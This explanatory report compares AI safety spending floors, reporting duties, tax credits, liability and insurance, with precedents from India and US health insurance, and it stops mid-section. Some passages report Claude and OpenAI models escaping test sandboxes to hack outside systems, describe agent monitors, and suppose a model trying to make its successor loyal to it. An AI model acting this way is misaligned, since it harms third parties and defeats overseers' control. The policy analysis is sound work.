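# Safety Spending Mandates and Compliance Reporting for Frontier AI Developers

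## What these mandates are and why they are proposed

A safety spending mandate legally requires a company to devote at least a set amount of resources to safety. For the companies that build the most capable AI models, those resources could be money, staff or compute (the computing power used to train, study and run the models). A compliance reporting duty requires the same companies to tell a regulator or the public how they manage severe risks, what their safety tests found and whether they followed their own safety rules. A government can impose either one without the other. As of December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have reporting duties in law, but no jurisdiction is known to require a minimum of safety spending from AI developers.

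These rules apply to frontier developers, a small group of companies that train AI models using more computing power than a legal threshold, which several US laws set at 10^26 operations. California's law places its heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue also exceeds $500 million a year. Lawmakers are concerned with rare, very large harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that all the US bills among them cover cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most also cover loss of control over the AI itself.

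### What a frontier developer does with its compute

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a developer's use of its chips into three activities. Serving customers means running finished models to answer questions or write code. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods of building them. Safety research makes the models less likely to cause harm. All three use the same chips, so giving more compute to safety means that either customers get less service or the next model arrives later.

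Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its IPO filing. At most 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers and about two thirds or more to training, research and internal use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The filing does not give a figure for safety. Anthropic published one in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post that proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. About 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, which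 lowers the figure. It also cautioned that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Six percent of two thirds is about 4 percent of all compute. This is a rough guess, since one week in July may not be typical and the two thirds includes internal uses other than research. Still, it gives an idea of the scale on which one leading developer works when no law sets the amount.

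Safety research produces tools such as monitors for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. A monitor checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic runs one on the agents that do its own research and engineering. Soni reported that in August 2026 the monitor checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Building such a system requires research to find out which dangerous actions it misses and how often it blocks harmless ones.

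In a safety evaluation, the developer or an outsider tests what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do, in order to judge its risk. Testers might put a model inside a sealed copy of a company's network, tell it to break into a particular server, and count how often it succeeds. A high success rate suggests that the model could help a criminal break into a real company's network. The copy needs to be sealed so that the model can't reach real systems during the test. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

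### Duties on inputs, process and outcomes

AI rules can impose three kinds of duty. An input duty sets what a company must put into safety. The main example is a spending floor, which is a legal minimum of money, staff or compute. A process duty requires the company to test its models, document and report the results, and let an auditor check. An outcome duty sets a level of risk that the company must stay below. A city that wants cleaner restaurant kitchens has the same options. It could make every restaurant spend 5 percent of its revenue on cleaning, make them keep a cleaning log and show it to an inspector, or set a maximum bacteria count for worktops and leave the method to the cook.

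*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative ideas from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would require developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research, publish that research, and give auditors the same access as employees. In the version the group considers best, it would also cap the risk that each company may run, with "less than 1% existential risk per month" as an example.

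The group says it does not go straight to the risk cap because auditors can count compute, but nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. Independent assessors would have to estimate that risk, and the companies would press them to estimate low. But compute is only a proxy for what the public cares about, and a company could meet its required percentage and still run a dangerous model. The example figure also shows how hard it is to choose an acceptable level of risk. US aviation rules, which the group cites for comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

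Real proposals do not always fit under one heading. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers log every computing job and publish how much compute goes to each purpose. This is a process duty concerning inputs, and a spending floor would need something like it to be enforceable. In September 2026, US senators were discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This duty lies somewhere between process and outcome, depending heavily on what "reasonable" means, which Reuters could not determine in its report, published by Business Standard as *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

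The distinction matters because a company can do everything a process duty requires (compliance) without reducing the risk enough (adequacy). In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This looks right about the law, but it is too sweeping about proposals if it includes work like the AI Futures Project's risk cap, though that is a research group's sketch that nobody has turned into a bill.

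### Why a company may spend too little

The economic case for making companies do more safety work is that other people can bear much of the harm when things go wrong. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the harm falls on people who never bought anything from the developer. Some victims could sue, but many could not prove which model was involved or what difference it made. A company that weighs the cost of safety work only against its own likely losses therefore ignores the harm to everyone else.

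Stricter liability would help with this, but only up to the point where damages would bankrupt the developer. In a hypothetical example, a developer worth $100 billion plans a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and $3 billion of safety work would halve that chance. The work would save society half a percent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion on average, which is more than it costs. But the company can lose only the $100 billion it has, so its own average saving is $500 million. On money alone, it would turn the work down, even if the courts made it liable for all the damage. The gap between society's saving and the company's grows with the size of the possible disaster.

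Competition also weakens a company's reasons to do safety research voluntarily. A lab that discovers a good way to catch deceptive models and publishes it pays the whole cost, while its competitors use the method for free. The AI Futures Project relies on this effect in its own plan. It argues that if companies must publish whatever they do with their safety compute, they will have little reason to slip capability work into that budget, since they would be paying for their competitors' progress. A lab could protect its investment in safety research by keeping the results secret, but then every other lab has to repeat the work or go without it. Safety compute is also expensive at the moment. Anthropic's filing describes customer demand that exceeds the compute available, so the company could have rented out the chips it uses for safety or used them to keep up with competitors.

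*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The supplier first decides how much to invest in safety and then bargains with each agency over the price of access. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. The supplier may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole, because its safety work benefits every agency but it captures only part of that benefit through bargaining. The agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because fewer accidents lower an agency's costs and help it take business from its rivals.

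This supports part of the case. Market incentives do produce some investment in safety, and the shortfall is likely at the company that builds the underlying model, which the mandates target. But Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and studies everyday failures such as toxic or unqualified answers, so the argument about disasters has to rest on the reasoning about bankruptcy and harm that companies don't pay for. He also tests a different remedy, a required minimum level of safety, which is an outcome duty. He finds that it raises investment but warns that a strict minimum cuts profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. His result doesn't directly show what a minimum level of spending would do.

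This reasoning predicts that companies will spend less than they should, but it does not show whether Anthropic's 6 percent is too little by a tenth or by a factor of ten. Companies have also made voluntary promises, including OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote a fifth of the compute it had then secured to aligning superintelligent AI. A company can withdraw such promises, however. ARI contends that over two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or found a way around them.

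### Where the law stands in December 2026

CSIS examined six US state bills (three of which have become law), the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a set of voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a model framework from Anthropic. All nine include the same four obligations. The developer must write a safety framework (its own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks), publish it at least in redacted form, assess the risks of its models, and take measures to reduce those risks. These obligations concern process, and none sets a minimum budget. CSIS also found that heavier approaches had failed, including a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, which would have required a shutdown capability. The bills that passed resembled what companies were already doing.

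The comparison stops in June 2026. The most important addition since then is the Frontier AI Safety Act, proposed by California State Senator Josh Becker. It would make major developers dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and submit to independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). The proposal includes a spending floor, but it is not law.

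Federal proposals have mostly focused on process. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would require testing, published safety plans, public reports on new models and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would also override some state laws on the same subjects. A federal law of this kind could therefore replace parts of the state reporting rules. The law firm calls the bill an early draft and one of several competing proposals.

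### The White House Accord

The federal government does have a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The sixth executive, Jensen Huang, runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

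The two-page document commits each company to four layers of control and audit. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and after release, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into systems they should not access. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that problems are fixed. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and is responsible for making sure the company acts on them.

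The Accord has no legal force. Mascellino reported that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists self-policing among its terms. But the signatories wrote that, in time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*.

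The Accord specifies no sum, headcount or share of compute for any of the four layers, so a company could honour it with a team of three or of three hundred. The outside auditor checks only compliance, meaning whether the controls are "operating as intended". The Accord leaves the companies to decide whether those controls would be enough, and they are to meet regularly and agree on standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method.

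### Devices from energy regulation

Nobody has run a spending floor for AI safety, so designers have to look to other industries where governments have imposed costly obligations. Electricity and fuel regulation is the richest source of precedents. Many US states require electricity suppliers to get a share of their power from renewable sources, and federal law requires fuel companies to blend in biofuels. Lawmakers worried that the required product might be scarce or very expensive, so they included provisions for relief. Under a cost cap, the regulator reduces or suspends an obligation once its cost reaches a set limit. An alternative compliance payment lets a company comply by paying a fixed price for each unit of shortfall. An off-ramp suspends, ends or replaces the obligation when a stated condition is met.

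No AI proposal is known to have adopted any of these by name. Becker's bill, as KALW describes it, consists of the percentage, the public reports and the verification. But some of the research proposals contain similar mechanisms. Gan analyses a regulator who limits how much service customers may lose to safety work, which functions as a cost cap measured in service instead of dollars. The AI Futures Project would let a developer donate its safety compute to outside non-profit groups instead of using it in-house, and it would consider loosening its risk cap if China sped up.

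## Choosing between a duty to spend, a duty to report and other instruments

A regulator can only enforce a rule about something it can observe. Chips are easy to count, while the probability of a disaster that has never happened is very hard to estimate. Most instruments a government might use depend on measurements of intermediate difficulty. A designer also needs to know how a rule could fail even if every company appeared to obey it, and what a company would gain by evading it, because that affects how hard the company will try.

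The table compares seven instruments on these points. Relabelling means reclassifying existing spending so that it counts towards a requirement, without doing more of the required work.

| Instrument | What the regulator must observe | What a company gains by evading it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending floor | Total resources, and how much of them goes to real safety work | More chips and staff for products and new models | Companies reach the percentage with relabelled or useless work |
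| Reporting duty | Whether reports are complete and true | Bad news and trade secrets stay private | Reports are accurate but nobody acts on them |
| Subsidy or tax credit | Safety work the company would not have done anyway | Public money for existing work | Safety budgets grow on paper only |
| Audit with fines | Whether the company meets a defined standard | The cost of meeting the standard | Companies pass audits against a weak standard |
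| Liability | The harm, and which company caused it | No damages to pay | The damage exceeds the company's assets, or victims cannot prove the cause |
| Compulsory insurance | What the policy covers, and who the insurer is | Lower premiums and less outside scrutiny | The policy excludes catastrophes |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | The probability of a future disaster | Freedom to train and release models sooner | Assessors estimate too low |

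### Reporting, audits and fines

California has moved from proposing liability to requiring reporting. Its 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made some developers liable for harm their models caused, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, instead requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

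A reporting duty is easier for the state to enforce than most alternatives, because officials only have to check that the reports are complete and true. They don't have to know how to make a model safe or how much safety work is enough. The drawback is that companies can withhold information that lawmakers didn't think to require. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which a model it was using internally reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

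The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that reached Congress in July 2026, would add independent evaluation to transparency and incident reporting (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Anthropic's draft bill would also let the government act on what it learns. According to Baker Botts, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent and would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The disaster would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

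Auditors need a standard to check against. An auditor can tell whether a company ran the bioweapons test it promised in its safety framework, but cannot fail the company for running a poor test unless the rules define a good one. Fines also have to account for violations that auditors miss. If skipping a test saves a company $50 million and auditors catch one violation in five, any fine below $250 million leaves the company better off on average.

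### What fines and subsidies do to investment, profit and adoption

Tsoy works out the effects of fines and subsidies in his model of an AI supplier and the competing businesses that use its model. Take his example of travel agencies with chatbots. Safety training reduces the cost of accidents, but each extra batch of training data helps less than the one before. The supplier's data helps every agency, though it is less useful to each of them than data from the agency's own business. An agency's cost per unit sold is

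c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the supplier's safety data and *k* is the agency's own. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the supplier's data carries over to the agency's work. The remaining terms are the cost with a perfectly trained model (*a*), the size of the accident costs (*b*) and how easily training reduces them (β). The agency adds data until the next batch would cost more than it saves. This sets a target for total safety training, and the agency supplies whatever the supplier has not.

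Because the agencies compete for customers, this target is above the level that would maximise the industry's profit. Each agency gains from the customers it wins with a safer, cheaper service, but the industry as a whole does not, because those customers have only moved from another agency.

More competition does not always mean more safety. It also reduces each agency's sales and profits, so a safer chatbot saves the agency less money. In the model, adding agencies lowers each one's target. Making their services more alike lowers the target at first and raises it only when the services are already close substitutes.

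Higher fines for accidents raise total safety investment but lower profits, so some businesses may put off using AI or decide against it. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, so they don't discourage adoption, but the public has to pay for them. Who should receive the subsidy depends on whether the agencies already do their own safety training. If they do, Tsoy finds that a subsidy to them raises total safety investment, while a modest subsidy to the supplier would mostly lead them to do less training. If they don't, the subsidy should go to the supplier.

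The same substitution could weaken a minimum that applies to the supplier. Suppose each agency wants 100 units of safety training and gets 40 from the supplier. If a law raises the supplier's contribution to 70, each agency cuts its own from 60 to 30, and the chatbots are no safer. The total rises only when the supplier's contribution passes 100. The rule might still save money, because the supplier does the work once for everyone. Substitution should matter less for catastrophic risks, which Tsoy leaves out, since a travel agency would do little about engineered pathogens anyway.

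Tsoy makes two assumptions that a real regulator can't rely on. He assumes perfect enforcement, so his comparison leaves out evasion. He also assumes that a known amount of data produces a given level of safety, which makes a minimum level of safety and a minimum level of spending almost the same rule.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a more worrying result with a simpler model. If the law sets a weak safety minimum only for the businesses that adapt an AI model, the developer can do less safety work, knowing that those businesses must make up the shortfall. The finished product can then be less safe than it would have been with no law. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the simplified costs and lack of direct competition between businesses in Laufer and colleagues' model. Laufer and colleagues also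 find that suitable standards for both the developer and its customers can improve safety and leave everyone better off. Their result is a reason to place duties on frontier developers even where the law already regulates the businesses that use their models.

### Tax credits and the price of compute

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25 percent tax credit for AI safety and security research. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the previous year, publish its findings with some redactions and maintain a public safety policy. The credit would expire after ten years.

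The short memo does not specify whether the credit covers only the increase in a developer's qualifying research spending or all of that year's spending once it has gone up. If a developer spent $400 million last year and spends $420 million this year, the government would pay $5 million in the first case and $105 million in the second, for the same $20 million of extra research. The yearly baseline could also encourage a company to bunch its spending in alternate years, so that every second year shows a large increase.

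A tax credit has the same problem as a spending floor, because someone must decide what counts as safety work. The memo lists eight areas, including data privacy and human-AI collaboration, where many companies would do a good deal of work anyway for commercial reasons.

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that tax credits are still worth having because they are politically feasible and can influence how a rich company divides its resources. Arbel compares them with the US tax credit for developing drugs for rare diseases, which changed where drug companies spent money they already had. He also thinks it would be irrational for companies to build elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research, which they already have every reason to fund. This seems too optimistic, because relabelling doesn't need an elaborate scheme. A company can carry on with the same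 research, describe some of it as safety work on a tax form and collect 25 cents for each dollar it relabels.

Governments could also subsidise chips for safety research. IFP suggests letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, contract with developers to support priority research. This support could include subsidised compute for teams working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). But a company that receives subsidised chips for its safety team can move its own chips from that team to capability research, unless the contract forbids it.

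The effect could even be harmful. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers racing to build a powerful system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. They assume that

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

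"Safety" here means the odds of avoiding a disaster. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. A and B are constants.

When compute gets more expensive, developers buy less of it, so they do less safety work but also build less capable systems, which are easier to make safe. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that higher prices improve safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper compute leads a developer to double the amount it uses for both safety and capabilities. The odds of avoiding a disaster then fall by about 16 percent if θ is 1.5 and rise by about 19 percent if θ is 0.5.

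Subsidising a single developer is also risky. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous, while a very large one improves safety because rivals can no longer keep up, which leaves the favoured developer free to be careful. A government that used a very large subsidy for this reason would be choosing the winner and relying on it to stay careful.

These results are all theoretical. Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model exactly, so they computed the outcome for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. They also acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. Without a good estimate of θ, a government cannot use the model to decide whether to tax chips or subsidise them.

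### Liability and compulsory insurance

With liability, a regulator does not have to decide in advance what a company should do. A court makes the company pay for harm after it occurs, which gives the company a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it. The US has not settled how liability should work for frontier AI. In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

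Even a writer who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance concedes, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that it does not solve the shortage of safety research that every developer could use. Damages make a company pay for the harm it does, but they don't reward it for discoveries that make its competitors safer.

The other limit is bankruptcy, since a company has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. After a smaller accident, a court could use them to charge the developer for the larger disaster it had risked, while the developer still had money to pay. This works only if a smaller accident happens first and the court can estimate how bad things might have been.

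Compulsory insurance could give an outside insurer a financial reason to inspect the developer, charge more for risky behaviour or refuse to cover it. But insurance can also make a developer careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, examines when the insurer's oversight outweighs this carelessness. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophic risks, where a race for market share and overconfident founders are most likely to distort a company's judgement. An annual premium makes the company pay regularly for the risk of a disaster that might otherwise seem remote.

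How well an insurance mandate works depends heavily on its details. Trout expects little from a rule that makes many companies buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of accidents, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would use captives, which are insurance companies they own. He would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that the developer does not own.

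It's not clear that any insurer would sell this cover. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for AI errors, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, and the head of a specialist AI insurer said that cover in the billions does not exist. A major difficulty is that one fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard liability policies.

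Trout anticipates this shortage. He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make the insurance industry offer joint cover if they do not. But he estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, or 2 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. Insurance might make developers more careful, but it could not pay for the worst outcomes.

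### A ceiling on risk, or a rule that waits for a threshold

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "pace" automated AI development, that is, to control how quickly AI systems improve AI. The AI Futures Project and IFP responded with quite different proposals.

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule is a risk ceiling. Several outside organisations would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe over a set future period. The regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the result to stay below the ceiling.

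The group's example of roughly 1 percent a month rests on grim assumptions. Its hypothetical assessors put the chance of an AI takeover at 75 percent if development runs at full speed, and think regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China. If three companies each run an independent risk of 1 percent a month, the total risk reaches 40 percent in about 17 months. The figure is therefore what the group thinks the US might achieve alone in a bad situation. The group does not claim that such a risk would be acceptable in ordinary times.

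A risk ceiling is appealing because it rewards anything that reduces risk. Suppose a company catches its current model trying to make the next model loyal to the current one. If the rule only requires a share of compute to go to safety, the company can keep using the model as long as it meets that share. Under a risk ceiling, the assessors should raise their risk estimate, and the company would have to withdraw the model or fix the problem.

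The group has serious doubts about its own proposal. The proposal needs competent assessors, and the existing outside review that the group cites, by the research organisation METR, gives no numerical estimate of risk. A monthly limit might give companies little reason to fund research that pays off years later. A hostile government could also punish a company it disliked by pressuring the assessors, and nobody could prove that their judgement was biased. The group worries that a badly run limit could displace rules that are harder to game.

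IFP would make pacing conditional. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers, building new applications, making AI safer or helping society cope with it. IFP wants policies that cost little, or bring other benefits, if the feared risks never appear. A permanent spending floor has difficulty meeting that test, because companies pay for it whether or not the risks appear.

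The thresholds do not exist yet. IFP asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write them into guidelines, along with advice on how to divide resources between capability research and safety. IFP does not claim that AI research is automated enough to justify moving resources today. Crossing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of a shift, so the plan leaves the hardest decision, whether to shift resources, to officials who might have very little time to make it.

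### Paying for effort when results are hard to measure

Unlike a risk ceiling, a spending floor rewards effort whether or not it achieves anything. If one developer spends 2 percent of its compute on safety and finds a reliable way to detect when a model is lying, while another spends 10 percent on experiments that lead nowhere, a 5 percent floor would penalise only the first. A floor also reduces the reward for efficiency, because a developer that learns to run its safety monitor on half the chips must find another safety use for the rest.

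A fixed percentage also doesn't guarantee a fixed level of safety. In Jensen and colleagues' equations, a developer that doubles its total compute and keeps the same share for safety becomes less safe whenever θ is greater than α/β. If systems become harder to control as they improve, the share may have to rise to keep risk constant.

The best reply is that a regulator can count inputs before anyone knows how to measure risk, which is why the AI Futures Project would start with compute allocations. The group also argues that corruption would be easier to catch, because a company's record of how it used its chips can be checked against what the chips did. It says a biased risk estimate is harder to detect because it may look like an honest disagreement.

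This reply is stronger for compute as a whole than for safety compute. The group expects regulators to struggle to separate safety from capability research, because most projects will involve both. Its publication rule is meant to avoid this problem by making it less worthwhile to spend the safety budget on capability research. Arbel adds that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so capability gains can look like safety gains. Still, sorting computing jobs that have already run is easier than predicting a catastrophe that has never happened, and auditors can improve by checking their decisions against the results.

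A spending floor is more useful as a way to guarantee that safety teams have resources than as evidence that a model is safe. It would need to be paired with a reporting duty to show how companies used the money and chips, and with some other rule to stop a dangerous model. Whether to impose the floor now or wait for a threshold, as IFP proposes, depends partly on how quickly safety research can grow. Waiting does little harm if a company can move thousands of chips to useful safety work in a week. But if it first needs a year to hire people and work out which experiments are worth running, a floor imposed when the danger appears will come too late.

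## What earlier spending mandates achieved

Governments have imposed spending minimums in other fields, and economists have measured how companies responded. India makes large firms spend part of their profits on social causes. The United States makes health insurers spend most of their premiums on care. China cuts taxes for firms that spend more than a set share of their sales on research, and although this is voluntary, firms face much the same temptations as they would under a mandate. All of these rules set a percentage of a company's own money, as a spending floor for AI would, whereas renewable energy rules require a quantity of a product.

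### India's 2 percent for social causes

Section 135 of India's Companies Act 2013 requires a company to spend at least 2 percent of its average net profit over the previous three years on causes such as education, health and poverty relief. It applies to any company with a net profit of at least 50 million rupees (about $770,000 at the time), a net worth of at least 5 billion or sales of at least 10 billion. Spending in the normal course of business does not count. When the rule took effect, in the financial year ending in March 2015, a company could also comply by spending less and explaining why.

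*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) compared firms the law covered with firms it did not. The share reporting any social spending rose about 33 percentage points more among covered firms. Most firms did not have to disclose this spending before 2015, so some of the rise may be existing spending that they had only started to report.

Investors seem to have expected the rule to cost firms more than the required spending itself. When news of a compulsory version broke in August 2010, shares in firms just above the profit threshold fell by 2.6 to 3.3 percent relative to firms just below it. Dharmapala and Khanna estimate that about one percentage point of this came from the cost of compliance and disclosure. Share prices are noisy, though, and the result is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level.

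The best data on spending come from the 100 largest firms, because the stock market regulator had already ordered them to disclose it. Fifty-five of these firms made a profit and had complete figures for both the last year before the law and the first year under it.

| Social spending before the law | Firms | Average share of profit, before → after | Total in billions of rupees, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
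| Below 2 percent of profit | 45 | 0.8% → 1.5% | 14.1 → 22.6 |
| 2 percent or more | 10 | 2.7% → 2.2% | 16.4 → 13.0 |

Total spending rose from 30.6 to 35.6 billion rupees, but the ten generous firms cut theirs by 3.4 billion, which offset about 40 percent of the increase from the other 45. After the law, many firms spent almost exactly 2 percent.

This might have happened without the law, because firms that spend unusually much or little in one year often move back toward typical levels in the next. Dharmapala and Khanna checked this using the 45 low spenders. The typical firm in the sample had spent about 1 percent of its profit, so without the law, firms that started between 1 and 2 percent should have tended to spend less. They instead raised their spending by about 0.4 percentage points, which suggests that they were responding to the legal figure. But the sample is very small, and the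 law covered all 55 firms, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

One explanation for the cuts is that the generous firms had been spending to build a reputation. Suppose generous firms spend 4 percent on social causes and the rest spend nothing, so customers can tell them apart. Once everyone must spend 2 percent, a generous firm might need to spend 8 percent to stand out as clearly, and may decide it's not worth the money. Managers may also have come to see the required 2 percent as the normal amount.

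*Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) found the same pattern over a longer period. *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (Tantri, 2023) reports that average spending rose from 0.7 to 2.2 percent of profit among firms that had spent less than 2 percent, and fell from 10.8 to 3.6 percent among those that had spent more.

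The fall from 10.8 percent overstates the law's effect, because high spenders too small for the law to cover also cut back sharply. Relative to those smaller firms, the covered firms reduced their spending by about 30 percent. They also increased their advertising by roughly the amount they saved, which supports the reputation explanation.

Summaries of this research disagree about whether the law raised total social spending. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022) concludes that it reduced the total, while Tantri estimates an 82 percent increase. An increase is more plausible, because the figures for the largest firms also show one, and the 33 percent fall that the Columbia summary cites applies only to firms that were high spenders before the law. The law therefore led many firms that had spent more than the required minimum to cut back toward it, but it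 still raised total spending.

It is harder to establish whether the money did any good. *Beyond disclosure*, a study of 238 firms in 32 countries, compared the social and environmental ratings of Indian firms with those of similar firms abroad. The Indian firms' ratings improved after the law, on measures of results as well as of policies and targets. Of the firms that started below 2 percent, 87 percent spent more after the law, but only 29 percent reached that level.

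The improvement came from firms that raised their spending substantially and had an expert, largely independent board committee overseeing it. It was much weaker where the money went to political causes or family trusts. But firms chose how seriously to take the law, so the serious ones might have improved anyway.

Parliament has since made the rule harder to avoid. Under amendments reproduced by Tax Management India, a company must transfer unspent money to a designated fund within six months of the end of the year, or to a special account within 30 days if the money belongs to an ongoing project. The fine for failing to do so is twice the amount due or 10 million rupees, whichever is less, according to the text of the law published by ICAI, the Indian accountants' institute. This is tiny for the biggest companies. Reliance Industries spent 13.1 billion rupees on social causes in 2024-25,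 more than a thousand times the maximum fine.

Compliance has nevertheless improved. The share of companies that spent less than required fell from 66 percent in 2019-20 to 37 percent in 2023-24, according to Business Today's *HDFC, Reliance Industries top CSR contributors in India*. In 2024-25, 48 percent of the companies on India's National Stock Exchange with a spending obligation exceeded it, according to Asianet Newsable's *CSR spending by NSE-listed firms jumps 23% to Rs 22,212 cr*.

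That last figure is weaker evidence against a ceiling than it first appears, because some of these companies may only be paying early. Another amendment, which Indian Kanoon reproduces, lets a company count any excess towards its obligation in later years. The excess is also fairly small. Sattva's *The India CSR Outlook 2025* puts it at 31.6 billion rupees in 2023-24, about 9 percent of the total social spending that Business Today gives for that year.

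### What US health insurers did with an 80 percent rule

The Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, requires insurers to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical claims and improving the quality of care, or 85 percent for plans sold to large employers. The share spent this way is called the medical loss ratio. An insurer that falls below the minimum must refund the difference to its customers. One aim of the rule was to make insurance cheaper.

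An insurer can raise its ratio of claims to premiums by cutting premiums or by letting claims rise. Suppose it collects $1,000 from a customer, pays $700 in claims and keeps $300 for overheads and profit, for a ratio of 70 percent. If it changes nothing, it must refund $100 and keeps $200. If it cuts the premium to $875, it meets the 80 percent minimum but keeps only $175. If it lets claims rise to $800, it also meets the minimum and keeps $200.

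The insurer in this example keeps the same amount whether it lets claims rise or pays the refund, but higher claims have some advantages. It can bargain less hard with hospitals over prices, or offer more generous cover that attracts customers. If the market allows, it could even pay $1,000 in claims and charge a premium of $1,250, which would leave it with $250. The rule limits the insurer's share of each premium, so the insurer can keep more money if claims and premiums both rise.

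*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) used the start of the rule as a natural experiment. Some insurers were already above the minimum and had no need to change, while others were well below it. If the rule pushed up costs, claims should have risen most at the insurers furthest below the minimum.

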